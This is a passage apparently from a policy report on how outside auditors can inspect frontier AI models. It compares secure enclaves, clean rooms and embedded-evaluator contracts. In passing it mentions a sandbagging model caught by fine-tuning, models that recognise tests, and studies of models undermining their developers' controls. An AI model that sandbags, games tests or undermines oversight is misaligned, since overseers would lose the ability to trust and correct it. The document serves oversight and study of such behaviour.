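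| Arrangement | What it protects best | What the auditor can do | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface with extra outputs | Weights | Read raw traces; measure rare behaviour with logprobs | Traces in bulk, if the limits are loose; know-how in single traces |
| Research interface for activations and fine-tuning | Weights | Probe, steer and retrain the model | Details of the architecture; the auditor's methods, which the company sees |
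| On-site work | Traces and documents in bulk | Read, search and question staff | Whatever the auditors remember |
| Secure enclave | Weights and the auditor's tests | Run tests that both sides have approved | Whatever the results reveal |
| Cryptographic proof | Weights | Confirm that a particular model gave a particular output | The output, and often the architecture |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds solid academic agreement that secure infrastructure can support deeper outside scrutiny, but also finds that what has been put in place falls short of what is possible.

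### Interfaces that return more

The simplest arrangement is a private version of the public interface that returns raw reasoning traces and logprobs to auditors whose identity the company has checked. The weights stay on the company's servers. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing controls from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, a record of everything each user does, and permissions limited to what an evaluator's role requires.

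The right query limit depends on what the company is trying to keep secret. A student model can improve a great deal from about a thousand well-chosen traces. A limit of 300 per auditor wouldn't prevent this, because four auditors could pool their traces and have 1,200. The company therefore has to count traces across everyone with access, and check identities so that one person can't open four accounts.

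Logprobs need a different calculation. An interface that scores any text an auditor supplies could reopen the leak of 2024, which revealed a model's hidden width, $d$. That method requires more than $d$ prompts and the scores of more than $d$ tokens after each, so the number of scores is at least

$$(d+1)^2$$

For a width of 4,096, that is about 16.8 million scores. With a limit of 100,000, the same method could detect a width of at most 315, far below that of any leading model. An auditor who scored a five-token command in a thousand situations would use only 5,000 scores. A cleverer attack might need fewer scores, so a company would want some margin, but this limit is well above what honest auditors need.

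Auditors' accounts are also worth stealing. The Compare the Cloud article *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* quotes Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI, a British defence think tank, who says the risks of giving evaluators access "remain poorly mapped and inadequately standardised". These risks include state-sponsored hacking and leaks of intellectual property. A company that builds a richer interface for trusted auditors has to protect it on the assumption that spies will try to use it too.

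### Interfaces for activations and fine-tuning

A more powerful interface lets auditors run operations on the model itself. For example, an auditor could have the company's servers record the activations at one layer, apply a probe and return the scores, or fine-tune a temporary copy on one correct solution and repeat a test. The blue team used the second method to catch Cedar, the sandbagging model, and it doesn't require the auditor to hold the weights. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need white-box access because models can recognise tests.

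OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for studying private data, has tried the basic workflow on an easier problem. Beers and Toner describe how the French video platform Dailymotion put data about its recommendations on a secure server and gave outside researchers made-up data to develop their code on. The researchers submitted the code, Dailymotion reviewed it and let it run, and the researchers received the results without seeing the real data. They found that Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. The arrangement also avoided a lengthy legal review.

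Dailymotion could refuse any question it didn't like, as model owners could in all of OpenMined's deployments up to then. The company also reads the auditor's code, so it learns what the auditor is looking for. That hardly matters for a study of video recommendations, but a company that knows how its model will be tested could train the model to pass.

Raw activations reveal a model's width, but the 256-number summaries that Goyal and colleagues used would hide it. Summaries of 3,000 replies come to 768,000 numbers, or 1.5 megabytes at two bytes each. A model with 744 billion weights would take up about 1.5 terabytes, a million times as much. A company can therefore cap the size of auditors' exports at a level that allows useful results but is far too low for stealing the weights this way. The cap doesn't protect small secrets such as a width of 4,096, which fits into two bytes.

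*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface for third-party evaluators that runs inside secure hardware, with a checkpoint that controls what leaves. The paper describes the hardware as ready for production use, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

### On-site work and clean rooms

Auditors can also examine the material in a clean room, a physical room or isolated computer system where they can read and analyse whatever they like but take out only what someone has checked. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries routinely use document-review rooms, escorts and background checks, and that companies can bar visitors from connecting their own devices to the wireless network.

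On-site work suits open-ended investigations better than an interface does. Wijk and colleagues, for example, could not have written all their requests to OpenAI in advance. But auditors leave with whatever they remember. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who works with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive items to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. This reduces the number of people who could leak a secret, but also the number who can check each other's interpretation of it.

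*TRUCE* (2024), a paper about keeping test questions private, considers letting a third party, instead of the company, host both the model and the questions. Both sides would then have to trust the host completely, and a thief would need to break into only one place to steal both the model and the questions.

### How much 1,300 transcripts expose

OpenAI showed its three investigators about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges in the copying campaigns it reported in February 2026, over 12,000 times as many. These counts may overstate the difference in the amount of text, because an agent's transcript can run to millions of tokens, while an ordinary exchange is short. The table is based on an assumed average of a million tokens per transcript and on Lambert's estimate for the exchanges.

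| Measure | Shown to investigators at OpenAI | Harvested from Claude | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,300 | 16 million | 1 to 12,300 |
| Tokens | 1.3 billion | 150 to 400 billion | 1 to between 115 and 310 |

The investigators saw between a third of one per cent and one per cent as many tokens as the distillers took, but their material was richer because it included raw reasoning. The 1,300 transcripts also outnumbered the thousand traces that Muennighoff and colleagues needed to improve a student model's performance in mathematics. If someone had copied all the transcripts, OpenAI could not have dismissed the loss as too small to matter.

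The transcripts would have made a poor general training set, though, because they lacked variety, which was one of the criteria Muennighoff and colleagues used to choose their examples. They came from agents taking the same hacking test, and many of the agents were working together on the same attack. They might have been more useful to a rival that wanted an agent good at breaking into computers.

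Keeping the transcripts on its own premises protected OpenAI much better than keeping their number small did. Even a hundred short snippets, at about 40 tokens each, come to roughly three millionths of what the investigators could read. But the room has to be secure. A thousand traces as long as DeepSeek-R1's would fill about 9,000 screens of 500 words, and someone with a phone could photograph them in 26 hours at ten seconds a screen. A company that lets auditors read thousands of traces should therefore care more about preventing photography and unsupervised access than about the exact number of traces.

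### Marking traces to identify a leak

A company could also mark each auditor's copy of the traces slightly differently, so that a leaked copy could be matched to the auditor who received it. The mark needs $\log_2 N$ bits to distinguish $N$ recipients, which is four bits for 16 auditors and about ten for 1,000.

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the choice of words. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, mention watermarks as a way to trace where a text came from, though they did not test them on material for auditors. They report that even the highest-capacity watermarks designed to be robust carry only about one bit for every roughly 128 bits of unpredictability in the text. If each token contributes one bit of unpredictability, a ten-bit mark needs about 1,280 tokens. An average R1 trace is long enough to hold several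 copies of such a mark, but a 40-token snippet is far too short for even one.

A company normally adds a watermark while the model is writing the text. To watermark a trace that already exists, the company has to change some of the words. Auditors then can't be sure that the phrase they are interpreting is the model's own, as with traces altered to stop distillation. The company could let them check important passages against the original in a clean room.

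Another method leaves the text alone. The company gives each auditor some transcripts that nobody else receives. If these make up 5 per cent of an auditor's set and the auditor leaks 50 transcripts at random, the chance that at least one of them identifies the auditor is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

An auditor who leaked only three would have an 86 per cent chance of escaping detection. The method also gives auditors working together slightly different evidence, and they would need to know this.

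Either kind of mark can discourage a careless or dishonest auditor from passing on traces in bulk. But a thief who rewrites the traces may remove a watermark, and marks can't show who told a competitor about a training method in conversation.

### How a secure enclave works

A computer normally has to decrypt data to work on it, so whoever controls the machine can read the data then. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, this protects the data even if an attacker has taken over the operating system.

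For an audit, the company supplies the weights, the auditor supplies the test, and neither sees what the other has put in. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how to do this, using OpenMined's PySyft software. The main steps are:

1. **Attestation.** The chip's maker has built a secret number into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each piece of software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. The enclave signs the hashes, and both sides compare them with the values they expect. They also send a fresh random number for the enclave to include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
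2. **Encrypted inputs.** The enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys and puts the public one in its signed report. The company encrypts the weights and the auditor encrypts the prompts so that only this enclave can read them.
3. **Approval.** Each side reviews the code that the other wants to run. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
4. **Computation.** The model answers the prompts inside the enclave.
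5. **Release.** The enclave sends the result to whoever the two sides agreed should have it, then shuts down and destroys its memory key.

The hashes are useful only if people know which software they stand for. If the source code is public and always compiles to exactly the same file, anyone can rebuild it and check the hash. One honest person who gets a different hash is enough to reveal that the software was swapped.

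Reviewing the code creates another problem, because a company's code for running its model may reveal the model's architecture. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out sensitive parts if the enclave guarantees that the hidden code calls only approved operations, such as adding two tables of numbers. None of these operations can send data out. The auditor can then be fairly confident that the hidden code isn't copying the test, without learning how the model works.

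### What the trials have shown

| Trial | Model | Test | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined with Anthropic and Britain's AISI, 2024 | GPT-2, standing in for a Claude model | Five entries from a public set of biology questions | Nvidia H100 |
| Pour Demain, published by June 2026 | GLM-5.1, with about 744 billion weights | Recording activations with an interpretability tool | Eight Nvidia H200s |
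| Google DeepMind with AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, August 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Private prompts designed to draw out harmful replies | One Nvidia H100 |

The 2024 trial was a rehearsal that involved nothing secret. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of this, and the rest was human work. Enclaves therefore suit a fixed test better than an investigation that changes direction. At the same pace, an auditor who revised the question a hundred times would spend about 45 hours getting approval.

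Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tested a much larger model. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that the enclave slowed the model by 33 to 38 per cent with the interpretability tool attached, compared with 5 to 7 per cent in ordinary use. The tool copies out activations at every layer, so the graphics chip can't replay a recorded sequence of instructions. It has to receive them one at a time over an encrypted link, and each transfer adds a delay.

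McCann-Sayles and Verma's timings suggest that the tool slows the model more than the enclave does. In one set, a task took 0.445 seconds in ordinary use, 1.567 seconds with the tool (3.5 times as long) and 2.168 seconds with the tool inside an enclave (4.9 times as long). They think a better-designed tool could avoid some of the delay. Their company, Tinfoil, sells the enclave service that Pour Demain used, so it has an interest in the result. But even a fivefold slowdown would be tolerable for an audit that runs a few thousand prompts.

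In August 2026, Google's commercial model Gemini was tested on an auditor's secret prompts inside an enclave. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google could not see the prompts and the evaluators could not see Gemini's weights. The auditor was AVERI, the institute where Brundage works, and it used prompts from the AILuminate safety test, none of which any model had processed before. AVERI alone decrypted and graded its results, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

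The guarantee was weaker than the announcement suggests. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that AVERI could not inspect all the software that ran Gemini or restrict it to approved operations, because removing Google's proprietary code would have taken too much engineering. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, and outsiders could not independently rebuild the operating system. AVERI wanted to hide the prompts from Google, which owned the model and the cloud and took part in the verification. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. It was still safer than sending the prompts in readable form through Google's ordinary interface, but AVERI had to rely partly on trust.

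By hiding the test from the company, the trial also addressed a different problem from the one that troubles most auditors. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google could not see the responses either. But AVERI sent prompts and graded replies, which is black-box testing. Only Pour Demain's trial recorded activations, and it used a model whose weights anyone can download. These trials have shown that the parts work separately, but no company has yet let an auditor probe the activations of its best model inside an enclave.

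OpenMined and Pour Demain want to try something closer to that in Europe. They presented a pilot proposal at an event in Brussels on 16 November, with staff from the EU's AI Office on the panel, as OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2026) announced. *A Blueprint for a Secure EU AI Audit Ecosystem* proposes starting with voluntary pilots and making audits mandatory only after they prove feasible.

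### The limits of the hardware

Using an enclave means trusting the chip's maker instead of the computer's owner. If the maker mishandles its signing keys, or works with the cloud provider to cheat, the enclave's guarantee fails. The maker also keeps the lowest layers of software secret, so nobody else can rebuild and check them.

Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Some attacks infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing, some interfere with the chip, and some give it false information about where its memory is. *Attestable Audits*, a 2025 paper describing a prototype on Amazon's cloud, notes that attestation helps because users can refuse an enclave whose software has a known weakness. It also lists the lack of support for several graphics chips at once as a limitation. Pour Demain's trial, which used eight chips, suggests that this limitation has eased. However,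 the largest models need whole clusters, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips could reveal proprietary information about a model.

These weaknesses matter more for weights than for test prompts, because an auditor can replace leaked prompts but a company can't undo a leak of its weights. A sensible company would therefore keep the enclave in a data centre it already trusts with its weights, as Google did. The auditor's secrets are then at greater risk than the company's, because the company controls the building.

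### What the results reveal

Every result tells the auditor something, or it would be useless. If a result can take $N$ different values, it conveys at most

$$\log_2 N \text{ bits}$$

A pass-or-fail verdict conveys at most one bit, and a count of unsafe replies out of 1,000 conveys at most ten. That is far less information than a model's weights contain, but a model's width, if below 65,536, takes only 16 bits, so a dishonest auditor could disguise it as two such counts. The company therefore has to check the auditor's code for hidden encodings like this, as well as limit the size of the results.

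Secure enclaves do little to protect raw reasoning traces, the material at the centre of the dispute, because auditors want to read the text. A trace that leaves an enclave reveals as much as one sent by email. Enclaves protect weights well, but few auditors insist on holding weights.

One way around this is to let a program read the traces and report only what both sides have agreed to release. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes an openly available language model that runs inside an enclave and carries out agreed commands. For example, it could count the transcripts in which an agent considered whether its target was a real company. The auditor would receive only the count, and no trace would leave the enclave. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarize information that is too sensitive to share directly.

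However, someone has to trust the program's reading of the transcripts. The AI agents that Wijk and colleagues used at OpenAI were often unreliable, but the investigators could check the agents' work against the transcripts. A company could let an auditor read a random sample on site and compare the auditor's answers with the program's. If they agreed on 190 of 200 transcripts, readers would know roughly how far to trust the program on the rest. But if the worrying cases were rare, a random sample might not contain any.

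### Proving which model the auditor tested

A company could give the auditor a well-behaved model and sell a different one. This could happen innocently if the company updates the model a week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days, and want those conclusions to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. Beers and Toner listed protection against switching models as a feature for OpenMined's future systems.

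The company can first publish a hash of the audited weights. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, but it would change if the company altered them. An enclave can then certify that the auditor's test ran on the weights with that hash. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building such guarantees into AI hardware, which could also prove that certain tests ran at regular intervals during training.

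The harder part is connecting the hash to what customers get. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could do it. This is a mathematical certificate that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. Write $c$ for the published hash, $x$ for the customer's prompt and $y$ for the reply. The company proves that it knows weights $w$ for which

$$H(w) = c \quad\text{and}\quad f_w(x) = y$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $f_w$ is the model with those weights. The customer learns that the reply came from the audited weights, but nothing else about them. In the basic version, the customer still needs to know the model's architecture, which is the form of $f$.

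Such proofs are currently far too slow to run for every customer, though a company might produce one for a single disputed reply. Rinberg and colleagues put the time at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models on the scale of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. At 100 seconds per token, proving a reasoning trace of 6,130 tokens would take about a week, and at 1,000 seconds it would take about ten weeks.

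Replaying replies takes much less computation. A language model chooses its tokens with random numbers that the computer generates from a starting value, the seed. The same weights, prompt and seed should therefore produce nearly the same text, with small differences between machines. Rinberg and colleagues describe a replay test that could detect almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.999), within 300 tokens, when a provider had swapped a model for a heavily compressed version of itself. Checking a reply is also faster than generating it, because the model can process a finished text all at once.

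An auditor could buy replies anonymously through an ordinary account and later ask the company for the random seeds used to generate them. A secure enclave holding the audited weights would regenerate each reply, including the hidden reasoning, and report only whether it matched. If the company had used a different model for 1 per cent of requests, about 300 randomly chosen replies would give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. The company would have to keep the seeds and exact settings for every request. Replies to known auditors would not show what other customers receive, because the company could treat those auditors differently.

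An auditor can run a simpler but weaker check without the company's help by testing whether the public model's replies are statistically similar to those from the audit. This would probably catch a completely different model, but it might miss a small change to the weights that affects behaviour only in rare cases. The logprob fingerprint that Finlayson and colleagues found in 2024 would be more sensitive, but the leading companies' newest models no longer return the logprobs it requires.

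Matching weights don't guarantee matching behaviour either. A company can change a model's standing instructions, filters or available tools without changing the weights. The published hash would need to cover all of these, and the company would have to publish a new one whenever it changed a filter, which could be every few days because companies keep adjusting their defences against distillers.

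All these methods also assume that the auditor knows which models exist, including internal ones like the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. A company could prove that its public model was the audited one while its staff used another model that no auditor knew about. To find that model, an auditor would need records of the company's training runs and computing use, and staff willing to answer questions about them.

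## Contracts, embedded evaluators and independent researchers

Clean rooms and secure enclaves limit what auditors can take out of a company, but auditors still remember what they saw. A contract can forbid them from later disclosing a training method or working for a rival, and it can set damages for breach.

How well this works depends on whether the company could prove a breach. Suppose a leak is worth $G$ to a dishonest auditor, the company would prove it with probability $q$, and the auditor would then lose $L$ in damages and future earnings. Leaking doesn't pay if

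$$qL > G$$

If an auditor could sell a bundle of marked traces for $1 million and the company had a 90 per cent chance of proving who leaked it, a penalty of $1.2 million would be enough to deter the sale. If the auditor instead described a training method to a rival in conversation for the same price, the chance of proof might be 1 per cent, and the penalty would have to exceed $100 million, which few auditors could pay. Most would keep the secret anyway, out of honesty or concern for their reputations, but companies don't want to depend on that. They also ask for rules that restrict honest auditors too but are easier to enforce, such as a ban on working for a competitor, since it is fairly easy to find out where a person works.

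### The pledges of September 2026

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this mainly on the grounds that tests of a finished model come too late to have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about the company's own monitoring or how its staff respond to warning signs.

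Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in September to admit embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He used the phrase "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already been discussing a joint standards body.

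"Employee-like" is a vague standard, because a new recruit and a senior safety researcher can have very different access. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of twelve research organisations that includes METR and AVERI, published a more exact standard in a letter titled *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than a hundred people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories ask companies to give embedded evaluators the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including the same data, tools and rooms, and private conversations with relevant staff. They make an exception for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

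The letter's other conditions concern independence. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report their disagreements. Evaluators should control their own reports, disclose conflicts of interest and be able to speak to the board without going through managers. They should also be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding, if their findings embarrass the company.

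Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator that month, and that OpenAI announced plans to let outside groups test models during training. METR had by then been working inside Anthropic for several weeks.

### The negotiations over publication

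The companies were less generous in private than in public. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would take secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

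The two people said both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, although one thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its work with evaluators. According to Stan's summary of its position, Anthropic lets firms it has worked with before choose their own methods, findings and what to publish, but reserves the right to check and approve reports by newcomers until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking sign-off on entire reports. Its usual practice is to cut confidential details and let evaluators disclose any large cuts.

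The accounts of the talks are anonymous, but Anthropic's reply confirms an important part of them, the right to sign off a report. That right is a form of editorial control, whatever the reason for it. The reply also makes Anthropic's terms for established evaluators sound less restrictive than some of them were. On 20 October METR, which had worked with Anthropic for months, published its review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto that review but did not use it.

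The companies could have accepted more. According to Stan, one contract that Reuters saw states that the laboratories already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent.

### OpenAI's pilots

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If all six work full time, that is nearly four times the labour METR's team put in at Anthropic. Apollo will test whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' controls, whether hard tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

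METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, but is glad of it.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, published the terms of its six-week pilot in the most detail. The table compares the terms in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* with the Forum's conditions.

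| Subject | What the AI Evaluator Forum asks for | What Transluce agreed with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as senior staff who do comparable work | A handful of models with raw traces; selected internal tests, transcripts and safety documents. OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Payment | None that depends on the findings; no other significant business | None, though OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
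| Redaction | Only for critical interests in intellectual property, security, public safety, privacy or customers' data, within a time limit | OpenAI can request cuts of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Unreleased models | No special exception | Transluce can examine at least one, but can't publish results about it |
| Disputes | Unfiltered contact with the board | OpenAI's contact person, then its executives and a board safety committee. Transluce can also go to the committee directly |

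These terms give outsiders much of the material that OpenAI hides from its customers, including raw reasoning. Distillation concerns are no longer much of an obstacle for assessors with contracts, but their access has other gaps. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

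OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. The industry has indeed agreed on no standards, but the Forum had published its conditions two months earlier. Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI is running the pilots, since nobody forced it to, but says they don't meet Altman's pledge.

On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. The narrower pilot may leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. In September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that embedding evaluators might achieve little if they lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

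### Confidentiality and conversations with staff

A confidentiality clause lets engineers speak freely about a training run because the auditor can't repeat the details outside. But if the clause covers everything that auditors learn inside the company, they need permission to publish the fact that managers ignored a warning, as well as the design of the next model. A company could also threaten to sue over a critical report, which might make a small non-profit tone it down. The Forum therefore wants narrower non-disclosure agreements and protection against retaliatory lawsuits. A safer clause would list the kinds of secret it protects and explicitly exclude the auditor's conclusions.

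Auditors also have information to protect, including their private tests. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that research on access has focused on companies' security and often overlooked evaluators' security. The contract can bar the company from using an auditor's private tests in training or giving them to the staff who do the training.

Having employees watch the auditors would make that promise harder to keep. An observer could stop someone from photographing a screen, but they would see which transcripts the auditors opened and what they were looking for. Engineers might also be less candid with a colleague in the room. Von Arx told NPR that employees help auditors by telling them what they are missing. These problems would be smaller if the observer came from the security team and were barred from discussing the auditors' work with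 anyone developing models.

Under Apollo's agreement, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. According to NPR, assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo also can't publish anything based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to a statement that Mowshowitz quotes.

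Attestation protects both sides from a junior employee's mistake, but it works less well when the employee is right and the company doesn't want to admit it. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. If its agreed access didn't cover those records, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something, and how that limited its conclusions. Readers would not know whether the engineer had been mistaken.

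### Work for rivals and cooling-off periods

Banning auditors from working at two AI companies at once reduces the chance that they will accidentally disclose confidential information. The ban causes little difficulty if it applies to individuals, because an organisation can send different people to each company. If it applied to whole organisations, there would soon be too few of them. OpenAI took on four organisations, and the AI Evaluator Forum credits the leaders of five companies with supporting the idea. If each of those companies also took on four, they would need twenty different organisations, but the Forum has only twelve members.

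Auditors who work at several companies can also compare them. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in risk assessment. An auditor who has seen four monitoring systems can tell when a fifth is unusually weak, while one who has seen only one company has to rely on its account of what is normal. This experience also worries the companies, because knowing that one laboratory's approach works better is part of the know-how they want to protect.

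A cooling-off period is a delay before someone can move between an auditor and a company. It can protect the audited company's secrets by delaying an auditor's move to a rival. It can also protect the audit by delaying a move to the audited company, since an auditor who hopes for a job there has a reason to be lenient. OpenAI's protocol for its pilots includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

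A company that cares mainly about leaks will want to ban auditors from joining its rivals, but the public has more need of a ban on joining the company they audited. AEF-1, the Forum's standard for disclosing an audit's terms, is weak on ties to the audited company. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that its employment question covers only people working for the company or a direct competitor at the time of the audit. A recent employee or someone negotiating for a job could truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

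One of Bak-Coleman's examples is the METR team member who had talked to Anthropic about a job during the November assessment. METR disclosed this even though the checklist did not require it. Another auditor might not, which is a reason to improve the checklist.

A four-year cooling-off period before former employees could audit a company would also exclude some of the best investigators, because they know where its problems are likely to be. A two-year ban on auditors joining any AI company would make auditing unattractive as a career to people those companies want to hire. Requiring auditors to disclose recent employment, and keeping those with such ties out of the final judgement, would lose less expertise. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology do something similar when they write medical guidelines. Bak-Coleman reports that experts with a relevant financial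 tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

### Redaction and notice of redaction

Companies have a good reason to check reports before publication, since an auditor may not recognise a trade secret or an unpatched weakness. But it matters which reasons for a cut the contract allows. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce allows cuts to protect intellectual property and "other non-public information", which covers nearly everything an embedded auditor sees. Apollo's terms restrict OpenAI slightly more. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable.

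That exclusion rules out the worst abuse, but it would be hard to enforce. A figure can both embarrass a company and help its competitors, and the company only has to cite the second reason. Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what laboratories consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an auditor needs to judge a model's risk. The Forum's list also includes intellectual property, so it wouldn't fully solve this. Anthropic could probably have defended most of its November redactions under the Forum's wording by arguing that the details would speed up other developers.

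It would help to make the company explain each cut separately. Having to write "reveals the size of the training run" beside one passage and "describes an unpatched flaw" beside another would make it harder for the company to remove a whole section out of caution. The contract could also require a substitute where one exists, such as a range instead of an exact figure, and set a date when the secrecy ends. An unpatched flaw may need to stay secret for weeks, and a training method for a year or two.

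The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is harder to justify, because it applies even if the results contain no secrets. Under the same terms, the public report on the Hugging Face attack could have covered only about one in twenty of the agents, because an internal research model ran the rest. OpenAI's board committee, which sits above the company's managers, will receive Transluce's complete findings, but customers and other researchers will not.

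All the evaluators who have described their terms with OpenAI have some right to tell readers that material was redacted. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and Transluce can say whether they "meaningfully impacted" its own. Transluce will also list the access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined, which should discourage arbitrary refusals.

The word "meaningfully" leaves a gap, as does "large" in OpenAI's reply to Reuters. Twenty small cuts might each leave the conclusions intact but together remove most of what a sceptical reader would check. A table giving the position, approximate length and reason for every cut would close the gap at almost no risk to the company. For some cuts, the position alone would reveal too much, but those should be rare, and the auditor could put them in a general category.

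### Payment and the choice of evaluator

Anthropic is paying Faculty but said in the same announcement that the arrangement should not work this way, according to an earlier report that Stan links to. Companies also pay their financial auditors, so payment alone doesn't make an audit worthless. The Forum objects to payments that depend on the findings and to other significant business between the two sides. The second objection could matter for a consultancy like Accenture, because if Accenture earned far more from selling services built on Anthropic's models than from the audit, even a fixed fee would not make Faculty independent.

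Transluce and METR avoid fees but accept computing power from the companies. This is a smaller problem, because an auditor can't spend computing power on salaries and usually needs it to run the company's models. Money from philanthropists is not automatically neutral either. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) complains that many of the Forum's members depend on charities linked to effective altruism and have staff who used to work at AI companies. Bak-Coleman adds in the later essay that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A donor with shares in one company might benefit from a harsh report on another.

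Ownership raises a similar problem. AEF-1 bars a company from controlling its own evaluator but doesn't expressly bar the company's competitors from doing so. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, a year and a half before Goodfire became an assessor at OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. OpenAI has also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. There is no evidence that either connection has influenced Goodfire, but they make it an odd choice for a test of independence.

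The power to choose the evaluator may matter more than any fee. OpenAI picked its four assessors and must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part. It can screen these employees for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible grounds, but OpenAI could also cite confidentiality to reject someone known for publishing a lot. To prevent this, the contract could require written reasons for every rejection and let the auditor publish the number of rejections.

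Auditors also have to consider whether a company will invite them back. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but have not settled its terms. Transluce will therefore finish its report on OpenAI at about the time OpenAI decides how much access to give it next. Nothing suggests that Transluce will soften its findings, but companies could prevent doubts about this by committing to several rounds of assessment at the start. A shared fund that paid evaluators and assigned them to companies would go further, reducing the companies' control over evaluators' pay and access, provided the companies did not control the fund.

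### Settling disputes

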